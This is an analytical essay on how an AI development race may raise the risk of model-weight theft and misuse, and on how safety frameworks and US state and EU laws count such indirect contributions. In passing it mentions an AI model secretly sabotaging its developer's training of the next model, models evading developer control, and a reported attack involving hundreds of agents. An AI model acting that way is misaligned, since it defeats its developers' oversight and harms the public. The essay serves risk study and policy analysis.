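Event and fault trees suit harms that begin with a clear failure. Carlucci and colleagues argue that analysts who use them tend to trace harm to individual parts and miss dangerous interactions between parts that are all working. An analyst can add a branch for such an interaction only after thinking of it. STPA, which treats safety as a control problem, is a way to search for these interactions. We can apply its four steps to the theft of a model.

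1. Define the losses and hazards. *E-LENS* (2025) distinguishes safe states, loss states that people find unacceptable, and hazard states that could lead to a loss. A stolen model that nobody has used yet is a hazard state for the public, and an attack with it is a loss.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can give which orders and what information comes back to them. In an AI company, executives set the launch date, a security team decides who can reach the model's weights, and software enforces those decisions. Logs and audit reports tell the security team and the executives what happened.
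3. Find the unsafe control actions, the orders that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out loss scenarios that explain why someone might give an unsafe order, or why a safe one might have no effect.

In the third step, the analyst checks each order against a short list of ways it can go wrong. For an order to restrict access to the weights, the results might be:

| Problem | Example |
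|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | A contractor keeps access after finishing the work |
| The order itself creates a hazard | The restriction also locks out the staff who monitor for theft |
| The order comes at the wrong time | Staff restrict access after a thief has copied the weights |
| The order lasts for the wrong time | Staff lift a temporary restriction before fixing the flaw behind it |

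The race first appears in the fourth step, as a possible explanation. A manager might postpone an access review because a rival is about to release a model. Or the company might bring the launch forward without telling the security team, which then keeps to the original schedule and finishes too late.

A loss can also happen when every part of the system works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains. Suppose a security team reviews every alert within an hour, as company policy requires. To train models faster, engineers install a quicker network, which lets a thief copy the weights in 20 minutes. Nobody has cut security or broken a rule, but the review now comes too late. An analyst using the event tree would record "no security cut" and assume a 2% chance of a leak.

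STPA ends with a list of safety constraints. One might be that the company must be able to interrupt any attempt to copy the weights before the copy is complete. Engineers can test this by staging a theft, without estimating how likely a real one is, so STPA is especially useful where there are no past cases.

But STPA's list of loss scenarios doesn't show whether a race adds 0.57 percentage points or almost nothing. An analyst could repeat the exercise for a company without rivals and see which scenarios disappear, but ten scenarios are not necessarily more dangerous than two. The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different people working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection.

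The analyst's choice of boundary is especially important for a race. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around a single developer and treat harm to society as a loss at a higher level. A race involves at least two developers, so its analyst needs a larger diagram. That diagram may show that nobody has the authority to tell both companies to wait, a finding that an analyst studying either company alone could easily miss.

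Outsiders also have to work from what companies publish. Using a related method for reading policy documents, Carlucci and colleagues found public documents naming someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but none naming anyone who could reduce it. They caution that companies may have such a person without saying so. If the gap is real, pressure from a rival could easily speed up a release, while staff wanting to slow it down might not know whom to ask.

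### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram is better suited to a race in which companies keep responding to each other. The analyst joins variables with arrows and marks each arrow with a plus or a minus. A plus means that a rise in the first variable tends to raise the second, and a minus means that a rise in the first tends to lower the second. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so a change in one variable feeds back to push it further in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is balancing, so the feedback opposes the original change.

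| Loop | What happens | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Company A speeds up, B fears losing, B speeds up, A fears losing, A speeds up again | 0 | Reinforcing |
| Backlash | A speeds up, does less testing, causes more incidents, faces more public pressure and slows down | 3 | Balancing |
| Ignorance | A does less testing, knows of fewer weaknesses, becomes less cautious and tests even less | 0 | Reinforcing |

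Drawing the diagram requires only knowing who responds to what, and the diagram can show effects that a one-way chain leaves out. For instance, the ignorance loop could weaken safeguards even if A's rivals disappeared. It could also weaken the backlash loop, because the public can't react to problems that nobody has found. Improving testing would affect both loops.

The diagram's weakness is that its signs don't show how large each effect is or how long it takes. An analyst can therefore use it to explain any outcome, attributing an acceleration of the race to the rivalry loop and a slowdown to backlash. The pauses after the incidents of July 2026 fit the diagram, but they don't confirm it, because a decision by every company to carry on would also have fit.

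To test the causal diagram, the analyst has to make a prediction that could fail before looking at the data. For example, the rivalry loop might imply that a company shortens its testing within three months of a competitor's major release. The backlash loop might imply longer testing after a widely reported incident. If testing times over many releases showed neither pattern, the analyst should remove the arrows for those loops or greatly weaken them.

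### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Few of these links have been measured, so most analysts would have to ask experts how strong they are. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the Delphi technique, in which people make estimates independently, then compare their reasons and revise. When the experts disagree widely, the team examines the assumptions behind the disagreement, but the experts don't have to reach full agreement.

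Comparing people's reasons for their estimates can expose a simple misunderstanding, such as two people imagining different attackers, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares. For example, superforecasters and specialists expected language models to more than double the success rate in the laboratory trial with novices, which found no such gain. They were estimating a fairly narrow link, with a known group of people and a result due within months. Estimates of how competition will affect security over a decade could easily be less accurate.

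How an analyst combines the experts' answers can also change the result. Suppose one expert gives each of three links a strength of 0.1, and another gives each a strength of 0.5. Multiplying the links gives 0.001 for the first expert and 0.125 for the second, which average to 0.063. If the analyst instead averages the answers for each link before multiplying, the result is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. It is safer to calculate each expert's whole chain separately and show the range, because a single average hides that the experts disagree by a factor of 125.

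Wisakanto and colleagues tell teams to use the highest estimate that remains after discussion, so as not to underestimate a risk. This rule is cautious for total risk, but it can understate how much one factor contributes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% without a race and 1.0% with one, while another puts it at 0.8% and 0.9%. The first thinks the race adds 0.9 percentage points, and the second thinks it adds 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Taking the highest estimate for each scenario gives 1.0% minus 0.8%, or only 0.2 points. To estimate what the race adds, an analyst should ask each expert about both scenarios and calculate each expert's difference before combining them.

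Experts can help turn a loop diagram into a calculation, but small disagreements about a loop's strength may become large disagreements about its total effect. Half of a panel might think the rivalry loop returns 0.6 of each push, and the other half 0.9. By the earlier formula for feedback, the total effect is 2.5 times the original push in the first case and 10 times in the second, even though the two halves might seem to agree that the loop is strong.

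### Flowcharts and barriers

Two other recent studies trace paths to AI catastrophe without estimating their probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents a flowchart for each of six risks, running from a hazard through an event to its consequences. It defines a catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. In the cyber flowchart, a developer deploys a capable model, an attacker uses it, and the attack could lead to catastrophic harm. The flowchart shows where a safeguard might interrupt this process, by limiting the model's abilities, strengthening defences or reducing the damage.

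The AI race appears in a separate flowchart, where it increases tension between countries and leads to war. No arrow connects it to the flowcharts for cyberattacks or biological weapons, partly because the paper covers one scenario for each risk. Analysts can miss an indirect contribution in this way when they divide risks into categories before tracing them. According to the paper, any event could trigger the war. That may be realistic, since small incidents have started wars, but it gives analysts little to look for. They could more easily test the earlier step, that the race increases tension.

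The paper also gives a historical parallel for each risk. For biological weapons, it uses the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator knew how to grow and dry the spores and had access to highly sophisticated equipment. The case is good evidence that a skilled person with a laboratory can carry out an attack, but it involved no modern AI, so it can't show whether a model could replace the skill.

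*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, applies a stricter standard of evidence. It divides a path to catastrophe into transitions and examines what could block each one, such as an evaluation that detects a dangerous ability or a restriction on what a system can access. Each transition needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others. In the race chain, proof that criminals misuse hosted models would slightly support the last link, but it would not show that competition weakens security.

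This approach is a useful discipline, but it doesn't produce an estimate by itself. The paper does write the risk from misuse as a function of an AI system's capability, its access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. It leaves the form of the function open and warns against multiplying the factors without a reason, because a single zero would make the risk zero. For example, a text-only model gives an attacker no direct access to outside systems, but the attacker could still act on its advice.

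It also warns that a safety measure can change which dangerous cases remain, as well as how many, which affects every method that uses conditional probabilities. Suppose that 100 leaks reach 90 amateurs, who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 10 experts, who each have a 31% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 4, or an average chance of 4% per leak. Better security then stops 80 of the amateurs and none of the experts. The expected number falls to 3.2, but the average chance per remaining leak rises to 16%.

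An analyst who looked only at the chance of catastrophe per leak would think the security had backfired. One who assumed this chance stayed at 4% would expect only 0.8 catastrophes from the remaining 20 leaks and overstate the benefit fourfold. Acting on an earlier branch of an event tree may therefore change the probability on a later one.

### Can a chain connect anything to anything?

A sceptic could object that these methods make it too easy to connect two risks. For example, cheaper coffee could lead to the theft of an AI model if researchers work longer, models improve faster, rivals respond and security weakens. More expensive coffee could lead to the same theft by leaving the security team too tired to notice an intruder. Each step is possible, but these chains don't show that the price of coffee is a serious risk factor.

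The objection is right that a plausible chain is, by itself, very weak evidence that one risk amplifies another. From a list of 20 possible intermediate events, an analyst can build 6,840 different chains of three events between the same two risks. If only one in a hundred sounded reasonable, there would still be 68 of them. Someone who presents one plausible chain has usually not said how many others they could have presented.

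It doesn't follow that all chains are equally weak. A claim that one risk contributes to another is a claim about what would change, by how much and through which steps, and people can check parts of it. Before giving a chain any weight, an analyst should do five things:

1. Name the counterfactual.
2. State the evidence for each link.
3. Look for other routes to the same harm.
4. Look for effects in the opposite direction.
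5. Say what observation would remove a link.

The estimated effect of the race on misuse depends on the counterfactual. "No race" could mean that one company develops AI alone, that everyone moves more slowly, or that the same companies continue under a rule requiring each to pass a security audit before any release. The audit rule is a good choice for studying security because it changes capability growth less than the others would, but it would be a bad choice for studying all the effects of a race.

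The evidence for the links in this chain is uneven. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge suggests that rivals can influence a company's promises, but there is no public case in which competition clearly led a developer to protect its weights less well and the weights were then stolen. Weaker security plausibly makes theft more likely, but no data support the invented increase of 30 percentage points. Attackers have used hosted models in documented cases, but nobody has measured how much more harm they would have done with a leaked one. An analyst should record these differences, because a chain with one measured link and two guesses can look much better supported than it is.

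A leak has less effect when attackers have other ways to do the same harm. A thief may gain only a few months' head start on open-weight models, and some attackers could do what they want through an ordinary account. If so, preventing the leak would delay or inconvenience them without preventing the attack.

Rivalry also reduces risk in one way, by giving companies a reason to guard their weights. The analyst should estimate this effect as carefully as the harmful one. The coffee story fails at this step because its two versions predict opposite effects and there is no evidence about which effect is larger.

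The last step requires numbers, even rough ones. Suppose auditors examined 20 launches under close competition and 20 without it, and compared how often companies had cut security. If the true rates were 60% and 10%, as in the invented example, the auditors would almost certainly see a large difference. If they found a rate of 10% in both groups, they could rule out an effect of 50 percentage points, but not one of 15. An effect of 15 points would reduce the race's contribution through this chain from 0.57 percentage points to 0.17, if the other links were unchanged.

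The auditors would need about 7,000 launches in each group to rule out an effect as small as 1 point, and the leading developers will never make nearly that many. A realistic study therefore couldn't prove that the link is absent, but it could show that the link is too weak to matter much, provided the analyst specifies beforehand how weak that is. The auditors would also have to compare launches of similarly capable models, or capability growth would distort the result again.

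## What safety frameworks and laws count as a contribution

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for managing severe risks, and three US states and the European Union have passed laws on the most advanced models. Each text limits how indirectly a developer's decision can lead to a catastrophe and still count as a contribution. A hypothetical case helps show where those limits are. A developer postpones security work because a rival is about to release a model. Someone then steals the developer's own model, and a group uses the copy to kill many people.

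### From "directly caused" to "higher odds"

Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined a catastrophe narrowly, as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that was "directly caused by an AI model" and would not have happened without it. The deaths that the stolen model contributed to might meet neither condition. The group made the final decision to kill, so the model arguably did not cause the deaths directly. And if the group could have used another company's equally capable model, the deaths would have happened anyway. If two companies had both lost such models, each could argue that the deaths would have happened without its own model, so neither theft would count.

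Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticized this definition on several grounds, two of which concern indirect contributions. She argued that it overlooked groups of models, which might together exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk even if each model is below it. An attacker could combine models that each passed their safety tests, or automation in many parts of society could together create a danger that no single system poses. Suppose an assessor ignores any model responsible for less than 10% of a risk. If twelve models are each responsible for 8%, the assessor ignores all of them, although together they account for 96%.

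She also argued that the word "directly" excluded important contributing causes. For example, advanced models might start an arms race between countries and so make a war more likely. To address this, she suggested simulators of interacting models and tools for analysing complex causal chains. But she accepted that simulations may not carry over to the real world and that long-term indirect effects are extremely hard to predict. Her criticism is therefore more convincing than her proposed remedies.

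The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to refer to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It drops both the requirement of direct causation and the numbers. Kasirzadeh had objected that nobody had justified the numbers and that companies with an interest in avoiding scrutiny might manipulate them. Removing them answers that objection but leaves more to the company's judgement.

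Two of the policy's four capability thresholds cover indirect contributions. One applies to AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model that secretly changed how its developer trained the next model could cross this threshold, even though it would hurt nobody at the time.

The other threshold applies to AI that automates research, partly because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat it as met if AI progress reaches twice both its expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, as long as automation is a plausible reason. A doubling from hiring more people or buying more computing power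 would not count. So the policy treats faster progress as a risk factor when it comes from automation, but not when a company speeds up to keep ahead of a rival.

The two remaining thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. For both, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its model's weights will make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This wording compares probabilities, so it covers the stolen model even if the thief had other options. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it for the less advanced threshold but does not guarantee that it will.

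### Rivals as a comparison

Another part of the policy applies if Anthropic decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry but that it should continue, partly because its own models add little to the risk other companies already impose. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

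These are useful checks on an argument that every developer could make at the same time. However, the required comparison covers rivals' models and safeguards, not how rivals would respond to a release. If Anthropic released a model and a competitor cut testing by a month to catch up, the added risk would count as part of Anthropic's contribution by Ord's subtraction, but nothing in the list requires Anthropic to estimate it.

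### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other large developers focus more closely on what one model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the framework's two capability levels. A High capability model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical capability model could open unprecedented new pathways.

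Here, a model "amplifies" a pathway only when its own abilities help someone do harm, such as by finding software flaws for a criminal. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Any pressure the model puts on a competitor is not part of this test.

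OpenAI's tracking criteria make such pressure hard to include in its framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A race is not a capability. A slow loss of public trust might be severe, but OpenAI would struggle to measure one model's share of it.

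Testing one model also gives limited information about what many copies could do together. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which makes Kasirzadeh's point about groups much less hypothetical, although the agents were all developed by OpenAI and were part of the same test. The framework may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening its standards as its models grew more capable.

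The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had the same basic design. It set critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and matched them with protections against misuse and theft. Model theft is therefore a central concern for all three developers, but only Anthropic's policy gives much attention to the competition that might lead to it.

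### "Materially contribute" in three states

California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an overhauled version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the overhauled version as closely following California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

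All three laws use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The Californian wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, and the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats it. So does the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state's Senate passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the enacted law closely follows the other states' definitions. A catastrophic risk has to meet these conditions:

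- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

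Under SB 53 as enacted, a risk qualifies only if it involves both a large harm and one of the listed kinds of model behaviour. Some summaries, such as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, list the behaviours alongside the deaths and damage, as if any one of them were enough.

"Materially contribute" is much wider than "directly caused", because several people and companies can contribute to the same deaths. Including "storage" means that a company that guards its model's weights badly could contribute to an attack without releasing the model. But the definitions set no threshold for how large a material contribution must be, so courts or regulators may have to decide.

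The list of behaviours narrows the definition again. If the group that obtained the stolen model used it to make a biological weapon, the case would qualify. If people directed the model through a cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 patients, it probably would not, because they kept meaningful control and the model obeyed them. People also directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, so even a far more destructive version of it might fall outside the definition.

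The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates. If the group killed 30 people in March and 30 more in June, neither attack would pass the threshold of 50. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have allowed deaths from the two attacks to be counted together. That draft also required more than 100 casualties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators lowered the number of victims required but made it harder to combine victims from separate attacks. The gradual erosion of society that Kasirzadeh describes would not qualify under either wording.

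### What a developer can and cannot blame on others

The laws exclude the risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that chatbots run on. A developer can use this exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. This prevents a series of companies from excusing their models by citing one another's. Anthropic's marginal analysis and OpenAI's clause about rivals both allow the comparison with other developers' models that the laws rule out.

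The laws cover some harms that AI models cause in combination with other systems. They exclude harm from a frontier model working with other software only if the model did not materially contribute, so they could still cover an attack that combines a frontier model with a specialized biology program. But they apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a group of smaller models could do equal harm without any of them being covered. California's legislators acknowledged in the act, as reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

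### How New York changed its mind about the thief

New York's original law treated causation more explicitly. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) preserves the wording that the amendments replaced:

| | As first signed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Causal words | "caused or materially enabled" | "materially contribute" |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Harm must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
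| Harm done by another person | Must pass an extra test | No extra test |
| Theft of weights that has hurt nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Not reportable |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the extra test, a thief's attack would count as the developer's harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it. A company that postponed security work would struggle to deny the last condition, but it could still argue that the attack was not a "probable" consequence. In the invented race, a leak leads to catastrophe 4% of the time, which is far from probable in the everyday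 sense, although a court might read the word less literally.

The amendments removed this obstacle, along with duties that depended on it, so New York law now recognizes more contributions to catastrophe but requires developers to do less about them. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the earlier bill, noted that it let the state act against a company with inadequate precautions before any critical harm occurred. The amended law mostly requires companies to publish information, follow their own frameworks and report incidents.

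The original law also covered some models trained on a frontier model's output to copy its abilities, if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million. The amended law covers such a copy only if the copy itself passes the computing threshold.

A clause in both versions lets a developer argue that another person, organization or factor was responsible for the harm, though it doesn't guarantee that the argument will succeed. If a thief had used the developer's model, the developer could blame the thief, and perhaps also the rival whose deadline it was trying to beat.

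### The European approach

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the EU market. That effect may come from the models' reach or from reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of victims or a single incident, so gradual damage to society could qualify.

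The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, "including their sources", and to keep the models adequately secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show compliance. Its list of sources includes a model's abilities, but also vulnerability to theft, poor security of infrastructure, the number and motivation of possible attackers, and interactions with other AI models. The Act also defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harms such as a death.

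This is the widest causal language in any of the texts, but it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of advanced models, and competition between companies is not a property of a model. The code's list of sources includes weak security, which a race between companies might produce, but not the race itself. An assessor could mention competitive pressure as the reason for weak security, though the list does not require it.

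### The stolen model under each text

The whole case now looks like this:

| Text | Security work postponed because of a rival | Theft of the model | Mass killing by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Covered if it breaks the company's own framework | Reportable once someone is hurt | Covered for weapons such as biological ones; probably not for a cyberattack that people direct |
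| EU Act and code | Covered if security becomes inadequate | Reportable under the code, even if nobody is hurt | Covered if the harm is large enough |
| Anthropic | Noteworthy changes to safeguards go into the next risk report | Covered for several kinds of threat | Covered if severe enough |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Covered if safeguards fall below the level set for the model | Security safeguards should prevent it | Covered through the model's capabilities |

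The first column contains an important loophole. The state laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased model weights, and to follow that framework. Postponing the promised security work would break the law even if no one ever tried to steal the weights. But the company could instead rewrite its framework to promise less. It might justify the change by saying that its rivals promise less too, but it would have to publish the change and the justification within 30 days, so the weakening would at least be visible.

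Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits. The Senate's text requires them every year from 2028. An auditor could discover in spring that a company had quietly skipped its security work the previous autumn, possibly before anyone exploited the weakness.

The theft itself can stay hidden for longer. In California, New York and Illinois, unauthorized copying of weights becomes a "critical safety incident" when it results in death or bodily injury. If a human-directed cyberattack with a stolen model injured even one person, the developer would have to report the theft, even if the attack did not count as a catastrophic risk. The developer would have 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in the other two states. By the time the theft became reportable, however, the attackers would already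 have used the model. The EU code instead expects a first report within five days of the company learning about the theft.

None of these texts provides compensation for the victims. New York's AI law, for example, gives them no right to sue under it, so they would have to rely on other laws. A bill introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly in 2025 would have made developers pay for some injuries regardless of how careful they had been, but only if the model "factually and proximately caused" the injury through conduct that its user neither intended nor could have anticipated. The bill would therefore not have applied if a thief had used the model to kill people deliberately.

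### The case for narrow rules

A prosecutor who blamed a developer for a race would have to prove every link in a causal chain. Suppose one company releases a model, a rival cuts its security in response, and attackers steal the rival's model and use it in an attack. The prosecutor would need to show that the release prompted the cut, that the cut made the theft possible, and that the attackers needed that model. Even if a court were 80% sure of each link, given the ones before it, it would be only 51% sure of the whole chain. A fourth link of the same strength would lower that to 41%, and the claim would fail under a "more likely than not" standard.

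Companies also need to know in advance which rules apply to them. California requires a state department to review each year which models and developers the law covers. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computing power threshold does well on all three criteria. A test of whether a model is "likely to accelerate competitors" would do badly, because the answer depends on what other companies decide months later. The criteria concern who is covered, not which harms count, but a vague definition of harm creates similar uncertainty.

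California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because he considered it too broad. He objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

Responsibility also matters, because the thief chose to steal, the attackers chose to kill, and the rival's managers chose to postpone security work when they could have delayed the launch. If the law blamed the company that released the better model, everyone else might have less reason to behave well. The law could also punish useful competition, since a company that releases a safer and more capable product puts pressure on its rivals too.

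### The case for wider rules

These arguments are strongest when the law is assigning blame after a harm, and weaker as reasons for leaving contributions out of an assessment beforehand. An analyst deciding how much to spend on security needs only a reasonable estimate of how much a theft raises the risk, not proof that a particular theft would cause a particular attack.

Narrow reporting rules also keep useful warnings from regulators. In the invented example, a leak raises the chance of a catastrophe twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4%, but at least nine in ten leaks might hurt nobody and so never be reported to a state regulator. If regulators heard about every theft of a frontier model, they could warn likely targets, help to investigate, and learn whether thefts were becoming more common. The state laws already keep incident reports confidential, which should ease a company's worry that a report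 would reveal its weaknesses to other thieves.

Requiring risks to be measurable can also exclude large risks that are hard to measure. OpenAI has a sensible reason for the requirement, because a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can tell whether it has been reached. But if every developer assesses only what it can measure about its own model, nobody assesses the effects that pass between companies, and the industry as a whole could become more dangerous even while each framework works as intended.

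Broader rules could have drawbacks. A company required to describe every way it might contribute to a catastrophe could produce hundreds of pages of speculation, and a regulator might easily miss the two or three serious risks in them. The company might also list so many remote possibilities that it could later claim to have disclosed anything that went wrong.

The best compromise is probably to keep penalties narrow but broaden the duties to assess and report, as the EU code partly does. The broader duties can still concern definite facts. For example, a law could require a developer to record each time it shortened a safety test or postponed security work, and whether a competitor's plans were among the reasons. The developer already knows this, so it would not have to predict how a race will end, and an auditor could check the answer against internal messages and schedules. After a few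 years, these records would also provide some of the missing evidence on how often competition weakens safeguards.

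## Whether to act on the contributing risk or the final harm

Even if a race between developers makes a misuse catastrophe more likely, slowing the race may not be the best way to prevent one. Money spent on protecting models from theft, or on preparing for an attack, might do more. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2023 that because AI risks are connected, people who want to prevent an existential catastrophe should not work only on the risks that would cause one directly. They thought these people had mostly done targeted work, such as research on controlling AI systems, and should now pursue broad measures too.

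They add that society is increasingly willing to address many kinds of AI risk, and that people who ignore smaller harms come to see them as normal. In one of their fictional stories, a hacker uses a company's model to attack a bank and fails, but gets further than anyone has before. The company blocks that kind of help and changes little else. When its chief risk officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive answers that everything turned out fine last time. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

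The claim that people shouldn't work only on direct risks is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget between direct and contributing risks. A connection between two risks may be too weak to matter or too hard to change.

### Targeted and broad work

Hendrycks and colleagues took the distinction from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead described a spectrum of ways to influence the distant future. Targeted attempts aim at fairly specific effects, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad attempts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on benefits that spread in ways nobody can foresee. He admitted that nobody knew where on it the best opportunities were. In a talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013),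 he contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's general capacity to meet many possible challenges.

EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* notes that a measure can be called "broad" because it works through many separate paths or because it works through many successive steps. Some writers therefore use "broad" and "narrow" for the number of paths, and "indirect" and "direct" for the number of steps. The bed nets and the promotion of peace in the next table are EA Forum's examples.

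| | Few steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Few paths | Giving people bed nets against malaria | Lobbying for a law that funds inspectors who check how AI companies store their models |
| Many paths | Storing food for any disaster that ruins harvests | Promoting peace |

Work on a contributing risk can be targeted rather than broad. Better security at an AI company reduces a contributing risk, but mainly by making models harder to steal. Ending the AI race would have broader effects, since it could also lead to longer safety tests and give governments more time to prepare. Several of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, such as hiring outside testers and appointing a chief risk officer, are much more targeted than Beckstead's example of education.

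### The case for each

The case for broad work is strongest when nobody can foresee the danger. Gwern Branwen, quoted on the EA Forum, imagines an Englishman in 1500 trying to save humanity from destruction. The man achieves nothing by spending his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could have made a small but real contribution through trade or science, which eventually gave people vaccines and the wealth to pay for prevention. Brian Tomasik similarly argues that an altruist in 1800 would have known too little to choose the right specific problem, but might have guessed that peace and good institutions would matter.

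These examples benefit from hindsight. Science turned out to be a good choice, but many people in 1500 would have thought the best way to improve the world in general was to spread their religion, by war if necessary. Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so people today can try to reduce it directly, which nobody could do in 1500. This is a good reply for risks we can already describe, but it doesn't help with dangers from technologies nobody has imagined yet.

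Ord also notes that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. Suppose each doubling of a field's funding does as much good as the previous doubling. If broad work has 10,000 times as much money, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields only if doubling broad work's funding would do 10,000 times as much good as doubling targeted work's funding.

But a field can be well funded overall and still have neglected areas. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) therefore considers broad work on peace and international cooperation separately from more specific projects. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, thousands of people already work on preventing war, but few of them understand both international conflict and advanced AI. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about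 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks.

Beckstead favoured targeted work more strongly by the time Wiblin (2017) interviewed him in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. He had been waiting for someone more knowledgeable to explain why AI mattered less than it seemed, and nobody had. He also thought broad goals such as economic growth were already popular. But he said someone who thinks we can't plan more than five or ten years ahead should lean towards broad work.

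Wiblin raised a different problem, which is that general progress also helps people who do harm, intentionally or not. Beckstead saw reasonable arguments on both sides. The problem is serious for AI because faster economic growth could also fund a faster race to develop it. One answer is to choose broad work that improves prevention more than it increases the danger. In *A long run perspective on strategic cause selection*, Beckstead and Shulman favour better forecasting and research practices alongside work on specific catastrophic risks. They care more about whether policymakers understand existing science than about producing science faster.

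### Three measures against the same catastrophe

The invented race described earlier had a 0.96% chance of ending in a misuse catastrophe. Three measures would lower it as follows:

| Measure | Chance of a leak | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.96% | |
| End the race | 5% | 0.39% | 0.57 points |
| Keep the leak probability at 2% even when the company cuts its security budget | 2% | 0.28% | 0.68 points |
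| Halve the chance that a leak ends in catastrophe | 20% | 0.56% | 0.40 points |

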